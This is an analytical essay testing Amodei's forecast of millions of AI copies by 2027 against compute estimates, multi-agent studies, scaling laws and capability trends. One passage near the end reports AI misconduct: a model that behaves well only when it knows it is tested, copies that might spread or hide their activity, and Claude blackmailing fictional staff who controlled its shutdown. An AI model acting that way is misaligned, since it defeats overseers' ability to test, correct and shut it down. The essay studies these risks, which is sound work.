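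Engineers have found ways to offset some of these losses. In one method, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which Epoch AI estimates raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Chips also run faster with less precise numbers, and a finished model can usually tolerate lower precision than a model in training. These gains are much smaller than the fortyfold loss from long inputs.

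### Estimates of the AI workforce

Several people have estimated how many AI workers existing or planned chips could support. Davidson, using a method similar to the one above, estimated that the cluster that trained GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it, and he expected the number to rise tenfold with each generation. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that a company with AGI could run AIs equivalent to perhaps 100 million people, and soon afterwards run them at more than ten times human speed.

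Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI depends heavily on how much human thought a token represents. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, which would be the work of 80 million people if each token were equivalent to one token of human thought. A second method, based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks, gave 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods to reach an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. A third method, which compares the chips with the estimated computing power of a human brain, gave about 100,000.

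01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) arrived at almost the same number, 6.8 million, but for the whole world. It assumed that a digital employee writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second. It based one of its three estimates on customers' spending on AI, which measures how many digital employees they had hired, not how many the chips could run.

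The best recent estimate comes from Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of a longer Epoch AI report. The report estimates how many chips can be built with the high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that sits beside the processor) that manufacturers will ship from 2025 to 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on today's leading models. Li and Bye calculate that these agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, because agents don't sleep or take weekends off. On the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

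AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, makes the most optimistic prediction about speed. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. That would take about 670 million tokens a second, and the forecast relies on specialised chips and on large efficiency gains that AI helps to make.

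| Estimate | Hardware | Number of workers | What counts as one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | The cluster that trained GPT-4 | 300,000 | 10 tokens a second |
| Aschenbrenner | One company's chips when AGI arrives | Perhaps 100 million | 1.7 tokens a second |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for inference in 2025 | 7 million | A blend of thinking speed and tokens used on METR's tasks |
| 01.me | The world in early 2026 | 6.8 million | 100 tokens a second, 40 hours a week |
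| Li and Bye | Chips made with memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 | 33–171 million | One session of a leading model, running nonstop |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's chips at the end of 2027 | 1 million | 667 tokens a second |

Much of the disagreement comes from the last column. Aschenbrenner's worker and 01.me's differ by a factor of 60, regardless of how many chips each estimate assumes. None of these figures measures how many human jobs AI could do, because today's models cannot do every part of most jobs. Li and Bye's count is the most useful for checking Amodei's forecast, because it counts running sessions, which are what he means by instances. But it uses today's models. Powerful AI might be larger or need to think for longer, in which case the same chips would run fewer copies.

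### Whether clusters are on course for 2027

Hardware has kept pace with projections from when Amodei first made the claim. *Counting AGIs* used Epoch AI's work from that time to project that the largest training run of 2027 would take 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations. Finishing that run in 100 days would require about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, assuming each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak and 40% of that in practice. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the largest known datacenter, Colossus 2 in Memphis, already had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the power of 3.7 million by January 2028.

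An independent trend leads to a similar estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, and cited xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, as an example from 2024. If those chips were roughly equal to H100s and the trend continued, performance would double four times in the three years to the end of 2027. The leading system would then be equivalent to 3.2 million H100s, slightly smaller than Hyperion.

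Hyperion could run roughly 1.2 million to 6.3 million copies in January 2028, based on its share of the world's computing capacity. The world had the equivalent of about 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. Two more years at that rate would bring the total to about 100 million by January 2028, and Hyperion would have 3.7% of it. Applying that share to Li and Bye's agents gives the range above. The estimate is rough because it treats every chip as equally good at running agents, and Hyperion's will be newer than average.

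A single datacenter should therefore be able to run millions of instances of a leading model at about the time Amodei named. That is more than the first calculation's 1.7 million, reduced for inefficiency, would suggest, mainly because companies run models much smaller than the largest such a site could train. But these instances would run at ordinary speeds. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, which is about 30 times human typing speed and four times thinking speed. Amodei's forecast is on course for the number of copies, but on course for speed only if human speed is measured by typing.

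A country of 50 million geniuses would need 8 to 41 datacenters the size of Hyperion, which is between 29% and 152% of the capacity that Li and Bye expect from three years of the world's memory production. Taken literally, "50 million geniuses in a datacenter" in 2027 is therefore too high by about a factor of ten or more, unless models come to need much less compute to run. 50 million is possible if the copies are spread across the datacenters of several companies.

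### What chips, power and money allow

Capacity for running agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of operations chips can perform grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The difference arises because newer chips also have more memory and faster connections, both of which Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) counts. If growth of 4.6 times a year continued from mid-2026 to the end of 2027, capacity would rise tenfold, compared with about fourfold at the slower rate. Epoch AI expects the faster pace to slow, so the lower figure is safer for planning.

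The two tightest limits on chip production are memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of each in 2025. AI companies can therefore no longer grow by taking supply from other industries and have to wait for manufacturers to build more factories. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that its customers were still asking for more.

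Power is a smaller obstacle to one large site than to a country of 50 million. The largest datacenters now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, Hyperion would need more than 2 gigawatts, and 8 to 41 sites of its size would need very roughly 20 to 100 gigawatts. The growth Amodei described to Patel implies 30–45 gigawatts of new capacity across the industry in 2027. The whole industry could meet the lower half of the 20–100 gigawatt range, but not the upper half. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale datacenter takes about two years to build, so companies must already have started on nearly every such site that will open by the end of 2027.

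Cost limits any single company more sharply. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each automated AI researcher in an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, a million of them working around the clock would cost $193 billion a year. *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this was growing fourfold annually. Another year of such growth would bring it to about $160 billion, nearly enough for the million researchers if Anthropic used its chips for nothing else. The $22 figure probably overstates Anthropic's cost, because the comment appears to use customer prices.

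Anthropic would have other uses for the chips. Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. A company that finished training powerful AI would have to either rent the copies to paying customers or take capacity from those customers to run millions of copies for itself. The industry as a whole may instead have too much capacity. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the planned computing power served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if AI developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either prices will fall or many of the chips will lack paying work. Either way, a large population of agents would become more affordable, whether or not they had useful work to do.

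Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five tests had dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that rate held for powerful AI, a company that could afford to run 200,000 copies of a model at its release could run 2.6 million for the same money a year later.

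## What many copies can do together, and what holds them back

Amodei's sixth property is that the copies can work separately or together. Unrelated tasks scale easily, since a million copies can prepare a million people's tax returns in the time one copy takes to prepare one. Joint projects are harder to scale, and a country consists largely of joint projects, such as companies, armies and research programmes. So whether a million copies amount to a country depends on how much more they can achieve together than one could alone.

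### Why output rises more slowly than headcount

Part of any project consists of steps that have to follow one another. If these make up a share s of the work, and N workers divide the rest perfectly among themselves, the project goes faster than it would with one worker by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that has to happen in order limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If that part is 5% of the work, ten workers are 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred are 17 times as fast, and a million are just under 20 times as fast. No number of workers can get past 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. Copies that think ten times as fast as people also get through a chain of reasoning ten times as fast, which partly makes up for this limit. Their speed doesn't help when a step consists of waiting for something outside the computer.

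The law also leaves out the overhead of dividing the work. Ten workers form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 10,000 workers form about 50 million. Human organisations avoid most of these conversations by having people report to managers, who pass on summaries that leave things out. Teams of AI agents lose information in the same way. A single agent has a record of everything it has done so far, but an agent in a team has only the other agents' messages as a record of their work.

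Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of teamwork among AI agents. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with each model working either alone or in one of four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents never communicated and the system simply joined their answers together. In the others, they debated as equals, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent.

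| Tasks | Worst team compared with one agent | Best team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Software engineering | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because they can follow different lines of research at once. Teams did badly on the planning tasks because each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job needed its own agent. The team spent much of its budget on messages.

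These results probably understate what a country of geniuses would gain from teamwork, because the teams used models from 2025 and had to split a fixed amount of computing power, while the country would have far more. But teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Better models would therefore gain less from teamwork on tasks of this difficulty, although people would presumably give powerful AI harder ones. The 45% figure is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in results.

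Kim and colleagues also report that teams without central checking amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's rate.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes similar problems in an earlier study. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and often found very little gain over a single agent. They identified 14 kinds of failure, including vague roles, information that never reached the agent that needed it, and teams that stopped too early. Rewording the agents' instructions was not enough to fix these failures, which required deeper changes to how the agents worked together.

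*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes one such change. Its title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks recommended organising programmers like a surgical team, in which one person does the central work and the others support him. The paper applies this idea to AI agents and suggests that it limits coordination overhead as a team grows. If so, part of the limit on teamwork comes from poor management, which developers or the models themselves could improve.

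### Copies that make the same mistakes

A group usually judges better than one person because its members make different mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested whether this holds for copies of a model. They had ten copies of a small open model bet on which of two answers to a question was true, so that the market price would combine their opinions. If ρ is the correlation between two copies' errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if the copies always err together), then N copies are worth this many independent forecasters:

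N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The measured correlation, ρ, was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. As the number of copies grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so a million copies would also be equivalent to about 1.4. The market of ten chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%), and a market of 40 did no better either.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to a stage of training that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44, and mixing two families of models brought it down to 0.40. Even then, ten agents were equivalent to only about two independent forecasters. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which models may all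 have learned from the same texts, so copies might agree less on other subjects.

Larger models from different companies also tend to err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But some of this correlation would arise even among perfect forecasters. If an event with a 10% chance happens, everyone who correctly gave it 10% is wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how one assumes independent models would behave. Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of chance events, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers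 pick the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

Shared mistakes do the most harm when a group has to make a judgment, such as which of several drugs to test. They do less harm in a search, where one success is enough and the other copies' failures waste only computing power. But the copies have to try different things, and there has to be a way to recognise the right answer when one of them finds it.

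### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a search of this kind. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems at once. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. The work went roughly as follows:

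1. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the motion of a fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations), in about 50 hours.
3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution.
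4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

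The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 48,000 tokens per message. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, each sent a message about every 20 minutes. They therefore worked alone most of the time, which kept coordination overhead low. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

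By Epoch AI's estimate of how fast people think, 130 billion tokens represent more than 2,000 years of full-time human thought. A training cluster that produces 17 million tokens a second could write that many in about two hours. But it probably could not have found the proof in that time, because the successful group built on the Euler solution and on ideas that other groups had taken days to develop.

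The run shows that thousands of copies can contribute to one very hard result, but not how much each additional copy helped. OpenAI reported no comparison with 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem, so the last 9,000 agents may have made a large difference or very little. The Euler solution took about 5,000 agent-hours and the Navier–Stokes solution took up to 880,000, but Navier–Stokes was also the harder problem, so the ratio between them does not measure diminishing returns.

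Humans also managed the agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* described them as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff chose the problems, reassigned agents and decided when to share ideas, while Codex combined the ideas. A country of geniuses would have to make such management decisions itself. A model might have made them just as well in this run, but that was not tested.

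### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Mathematicians need no laboratory and no official approval to prove a theorem. Most other work depends more on the outside world, and Amodei discussed this at length in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He rejected both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrowed a concept from economics, marginal returns, which he illustrated with an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from more pilots. Extra intelligence is also of little use when something else is in short supply, and Amodei listed five things that might be:

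- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to build on the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict, however clever the forecaster.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
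- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Some systems, such as the weather, are hard to predict because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

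Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time as AI finds ways around them, though physical laws would remain. AI might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, help build a larger particle accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials.

He guessed that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. He was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The difference lies in the initial delay, since 1,000 years in ten is also 100 a year. If a treatment needs three year-long rounds of experiments, one after another, nobody can have it after one year, but with enough laboratories researchers could have a thousand such treatments after three.

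Amodei draws on the history of biology to argue that the field needs more intelligence. The same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. This history is good evidence that having more talented biologists would speed up the field, but weaker evidence that a million copies of one talented biologist would, since they might all overlook the same connection.

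Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI far beyond the level of a genius. The LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes his interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, in which Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at some tasks.

### How long society takes to change

In his footnote on social effects, Amodei predicts that powerful AI will arrive in one to two years and that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five. The two ranges overlap, so the lag between the two events could be anywhere from zero to about four years. The disruption could even come first, because entry-level work doesn't require Nobel-level ability, and Amodei thinks AI is advancing from the bottom of the ability range to the top. He recalls predicting that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, but in the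 footnote he writes "disrupt", and a disrupted job may still exist. Employment figures could therefore confirm or refute the displacement prediction but would be a poor test of disruption.

In February, he gave Patel the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Individual developers and startups adopt such tools many months before large companies do, because a large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve them first.

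Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when the models aren't good enough. Hiring a person is slow and risky, he said, yet employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. A copy of an AI could read a company's messages and files in minutes and draw on what other copies had learned, and an employer who had vetted one copy could hire any number of others. If AI could do the work, he argued, it should spread faster than new employees do. Amodei agreed that AI would spread much faster than earlier technologies, but said that the delays were real and did not all come from weaknesses in the models.

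Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much longer lag. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI would transform the economy over decades. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car or the internet, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A language model is a method and an AI code editor is a product, and he notes a "big gap" between the two.

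On this view, each stage brings its own delays. Organisations change their procedures slowly, and in fields where mistakes can kill, they need more reliability than a high test score can guarantee. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around the motors. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts the points about reliability and slow adoption, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

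Amodei responds to this kind of argument by saying that slow adoption will "merely buy us time". He expects startups to help older companies adopt AI, or to replace them if they don't. Anthropic's early profits support his view, but companies can buy a tool long before they reorganise their work around it. His reply is most convincing for office work that a startup can take over without anyone's permission, and less convincing for medicine, where a startup's drug has to go through the same trials as anyone else's.

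The disagreement also depends on how many of the abilities in Amodei's definition the AI has. If it remains a tool that lacks some of them, companies will have to redesign jobs around it, and the history of electricity is a good guide to how quickly they will adopt it. An AI that met the full definition could work "in the way a smart employee would", so employers could give it existing jobs with much less redesign. Evidence of slow adoption in 2026 therefore counts only weakly against fast adoption of powerful AI.

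### Where the comparison with a country breaks down

Amodei concedes that the analogy "is not perfect", because his geniuses might be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien in their motivations". A security adviser could not assume that the copies share the basic motives of a real country's people, such as wanting food, safety and a future for their children, so human history would be a poor guide to what the copies might do.

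The citizens of a real country also disagree. If a government ordered an atrocity, some soldiers would refuse and some officials would warn the press. Copies of one model would be much more likely to all obey or all refuse. Amodei raises a similar concern about relying on AIs to keep each other in check. He writes that companies use similar training methods, which "may fail in a correlated way", and that every system might derive from a few base models. The similarity does make testing easier, because a company can learn a lot about all the copies by testing one. But such tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested, and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of its tests.

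An AI company also has powers over its copies that no government has over its people. OpenAI moved its agents from one problem to another and replaced them with a newer model in the middle of a project. A company can also switch its copies off if they run on computers it controls and it notices that something is wrong. But copies might spread to other computers or hide what they are doing. In a laboratory experiment that Amodei describes, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. If a dictator owned the copies, as in one of Amodei's scenarios, the power to switch them off would only strengthen his control over them.

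## The argument from steady improvement with scale

Amodei gives two reasons for expecting powerful AI soon. One is that AI has begun to speed up the research that produces the next AI. The other needs no such speeding up, and he puts it first: AI has improved steadily for a decade as developers have used more computing power, so a few more years of the same should take it past people. He makes this argument in two paragraphs, which amount to four premises:

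1. For about ten years, AI's abilities have risen smoothly as developers added computing power and training tasks.
2. The rise is general, covering "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure".
3. The rise will continue for at least a few more years.
4. AI is already close enough to human level that a few more years at this rate will take it past humans at essentially everything.

Amodei presents the first two premises as fact and the third as a condition. His conclusion also depends on the fourth, which he never states. He points out that three years earlier AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, whereas some of the strongest engineers he knows now hand over almost all their coding to it. That is good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but not of how much it still has to improve.

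### What a scaling law predicts

While he was at OpenAI, Amodei helped to guide the best-known work on scaling laws, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and was one of its ten authors. The team trained many small language models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, then measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

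Their measure of error is called the loss. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. For models of the best size for their budget, the loss L depended on the training compute C as follows:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

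C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. With one petaflop-day of compute, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, so the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 7%. With 100 petaflop-days, the loss drops to 2.11 and the typical probability rises to 12%. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

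A similar formula holds for the number of parameters, where each doubling multiplies the loss by 0.95. A model's design mattered far less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. Many researchers therefore concluded that they could improve AI mainly by making it bigger, without waiting for new ideas.

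Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times as large but only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should instead increase model size and text by about the same factor. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with about as much compute. The main finding still held, as the error continued to fall smoothly as compute grew.

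The original formula cannot hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get its loss down to zero. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, partly because they had recommended so little extra text. The training run projected for 2027 from Epoch AI's data would use about 4,500 times that much. Developers have therefore gone far beyond the range of the 2020 experiments, and the claim that scaling still works rests on later evidence, much of which companies have kept private.

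### From predicting text to surpassing people

Amodei describes scaling laws more broadly, writing in June that they predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". The 2020 law predicts only the loss, and it describes diminishing returns. The steady improvement over time comes from exponential growth in spending. If compute triples every year, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by about 5% a year, but it doesn't predict whether a model with 5% less loss can run a laboratory.

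Predicting when models will overtake humans therefore also requires a rule for converting loss into ability, and a human level on the same scale. Kaplan and colleagues left the rule open, and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do, just as smooth growth in the whole economy doesn't show which technologies are behind it. Loss could fall smoothly whether models suddenly reach human level next year or still lack one human ability in ten years.

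Human performance on the loss scale is a poor benchmark for AI progress. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that people were worse at guessing the next token than even fairly small language models. By that measure, AI surpassed humans years before it could do most of their work.

In interviews with Fridman and later Patel, Amodei described progress on a rougher scale that does refer to people, from high school to PhD level. School levels measure how hard a topic is for a person who learns in the usual order. A model can learn doctoral material before it learns to notice that an experiment has failed, so its level on this scale is a poor guide to how much it has left to learn.

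### How fast test scores are rising

Tests of ability are closer to what Amodei means. Any single test stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than three dozen tests and requires at least four scores for each model. The index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. A model's index score predicts its results on individual tests well, which a single number could not do if each ability improved independently. This supports Amodei's premise that the rise is general. There are exceptions, such as GPT-6 Astra, which is better at mathematics than at programming, but the differences are only a few points.

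The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among models that don't reason this way, including all earlier ones, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. That April was five months before the first reasoning models came out, so they may not fully explain the speed-up.

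This record has been "unyielding" but not "smooth". In September 2024, extending the older trend would have predicted a top score of about 146 for November 2026. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The 28-point error equals two years of progress at the new rate. The error favours Amodei, but a trend that can double its speed within a few months could also slow down, so two years of steady growth since then only weakly support the word "cannot".

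Fable 5.2 is also ahead of the newer trend. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record model. If the trend were unchanged, a score as high as Fable 5.2's 174 would have about a one in twenty chance. The model's lead may be smaller than this suggests, because Epoch AI's scores shift between publications. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and the November newsletter gave it 169. Taking three points off Fable 5.2's score as well would put it two or three months ahead of the trend instead of five. One model this far ahead is a hint of faster progress but doesn't establish a new trend.

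### The part played by reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks, but the 2020 law did not cover this stage. Patel objected that nobody had published such a law for reinforcement learning, whereas public trends for ordinary training on text spanned many orders of magnitude of compute.

Amodei replied that he had expected the same pattern since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a short list of ingredients:

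- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a goal that a model can keep getting better at as training grows
- methods that keep the calculations numerically stable (two items on his list)

Predicting text is one such goal, and succeeding at tasks is another. Amodei said that other companies had published results showing that math contest scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks. If training a model ten times as long raises its score from 40% to 60%, reaching 80% takes a hundred times the original training time.

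Amodei also expects models' skills to spread beyond the tasks developers train them on. He compared reinforcement learning to the training of the first GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and was poor at other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do. When he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, though not very well. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks, so he expects it to produce the same kind of general ability.

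Part of the gain from reinforcement learning could be temporary. If a company raised the share of its training compute used for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning would get 50 times as much compute without any growth in the total. Tripling the compute every year would take about three and a half years to produce the same increase. After that, the share could at most double. If raising the share explained the faster growth since 2024, the index should have started to slow by November 2026. It had not, so either companies still had room to raise the share or other improvements had taken over.

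### How long computing power can keep growing

The steady rise depends on exponential growth in compute, which has to slow at some point. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The largest chip clusters have grown more slowly, doubling in performance every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. To sustain four- to fivefold growth on the largest single cluster, developers would have to train each year's model for almost twice as long as the last. A run of 100 days would become one of more than 300 days within two years, and the model might be out of date by the time it was finished. Companies can avoid this for a while by linking several clusters, but training compute should eventually grow no faster than the supply of chips.

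A slowdown of this size would delay Amodei's date but would not invalidate his forecast. If test scores depended only on compute and rose in proportion to its logarithm, slowing compute growth from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold would cut the index's rise from 14 points a year to about 8.5. Two years of progress would then take a little over three. The true effect is probably smaller, since better methods also raise scores.

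The size of the economy sets a harder limit, which Amodei accepts. He told Patel that compute was growing threefold a year, while he thought AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year. Once computing makes up a large part of the economy, it can't grow much faster than the rest. By Amodei's rough figures, the industry would add about 300 gigawatts of capacity in 2029. If annual additions tripled in each of the next two years, they would reach 2,700 gigawatts in 2031. At his figure of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that added capacity would cost $27–40 trillion a year, more than half of the $50 trillion that Patel said employers pay in wages worldwide.

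The tripling therefore has to end by about 2030, unless AI has already transformed the economy. Amodei expects powerful AI before then, but if it hasn't arrived, the delay could be long. Spending that grows by 15% a year takes about eight years to triple, although better chips and methods would make up for part of the slowdown. The steady-improvement argument therefore supports an early date much better than one in, say, 2034. Someone who thinks powerful AI is ten years away at today's rate of progress should expect to wait much longer than that.

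### Whether it "cannot possibly" take longer

If "a few years" means three, Amodei's deadline is January 2029. If the best score on the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will be about 200 by then. His conditional claim therefore implies that a model scoring about 200 would be better than humans at essentially everything. Nobody has placed human ability on this scale, so nobody can check the claim directly.

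Going from 174 to 200 would be about as large an advance as going from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, which took 15 months. GPT-5 completed fewer than 2% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 came out three months after AI began solving Millennium Prize problems and met 82% of the standards on Epoch AI's own tasks. Another advance of that size would plausibly bring models to professional standards in most office work. It's less obvious that it would be enough for writing great novels or deciding which scientific questions are worth asking, which "essentially everything" also includes.

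Amodei himself described to Patel an unlikely way the claim could fail. He gave a 10% chance that AI would miss a ten-year deadline, and half of that came from work that is hard to check, on which AI might improve while "we don't fully get there". The exponential could then continue on every test that developers know how to build while AI remained worse than people at some important things. The evidence supports the still striking claim that AI will probably be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues, but not that it "cannot possibly" take longer.

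### Work that is hard to check

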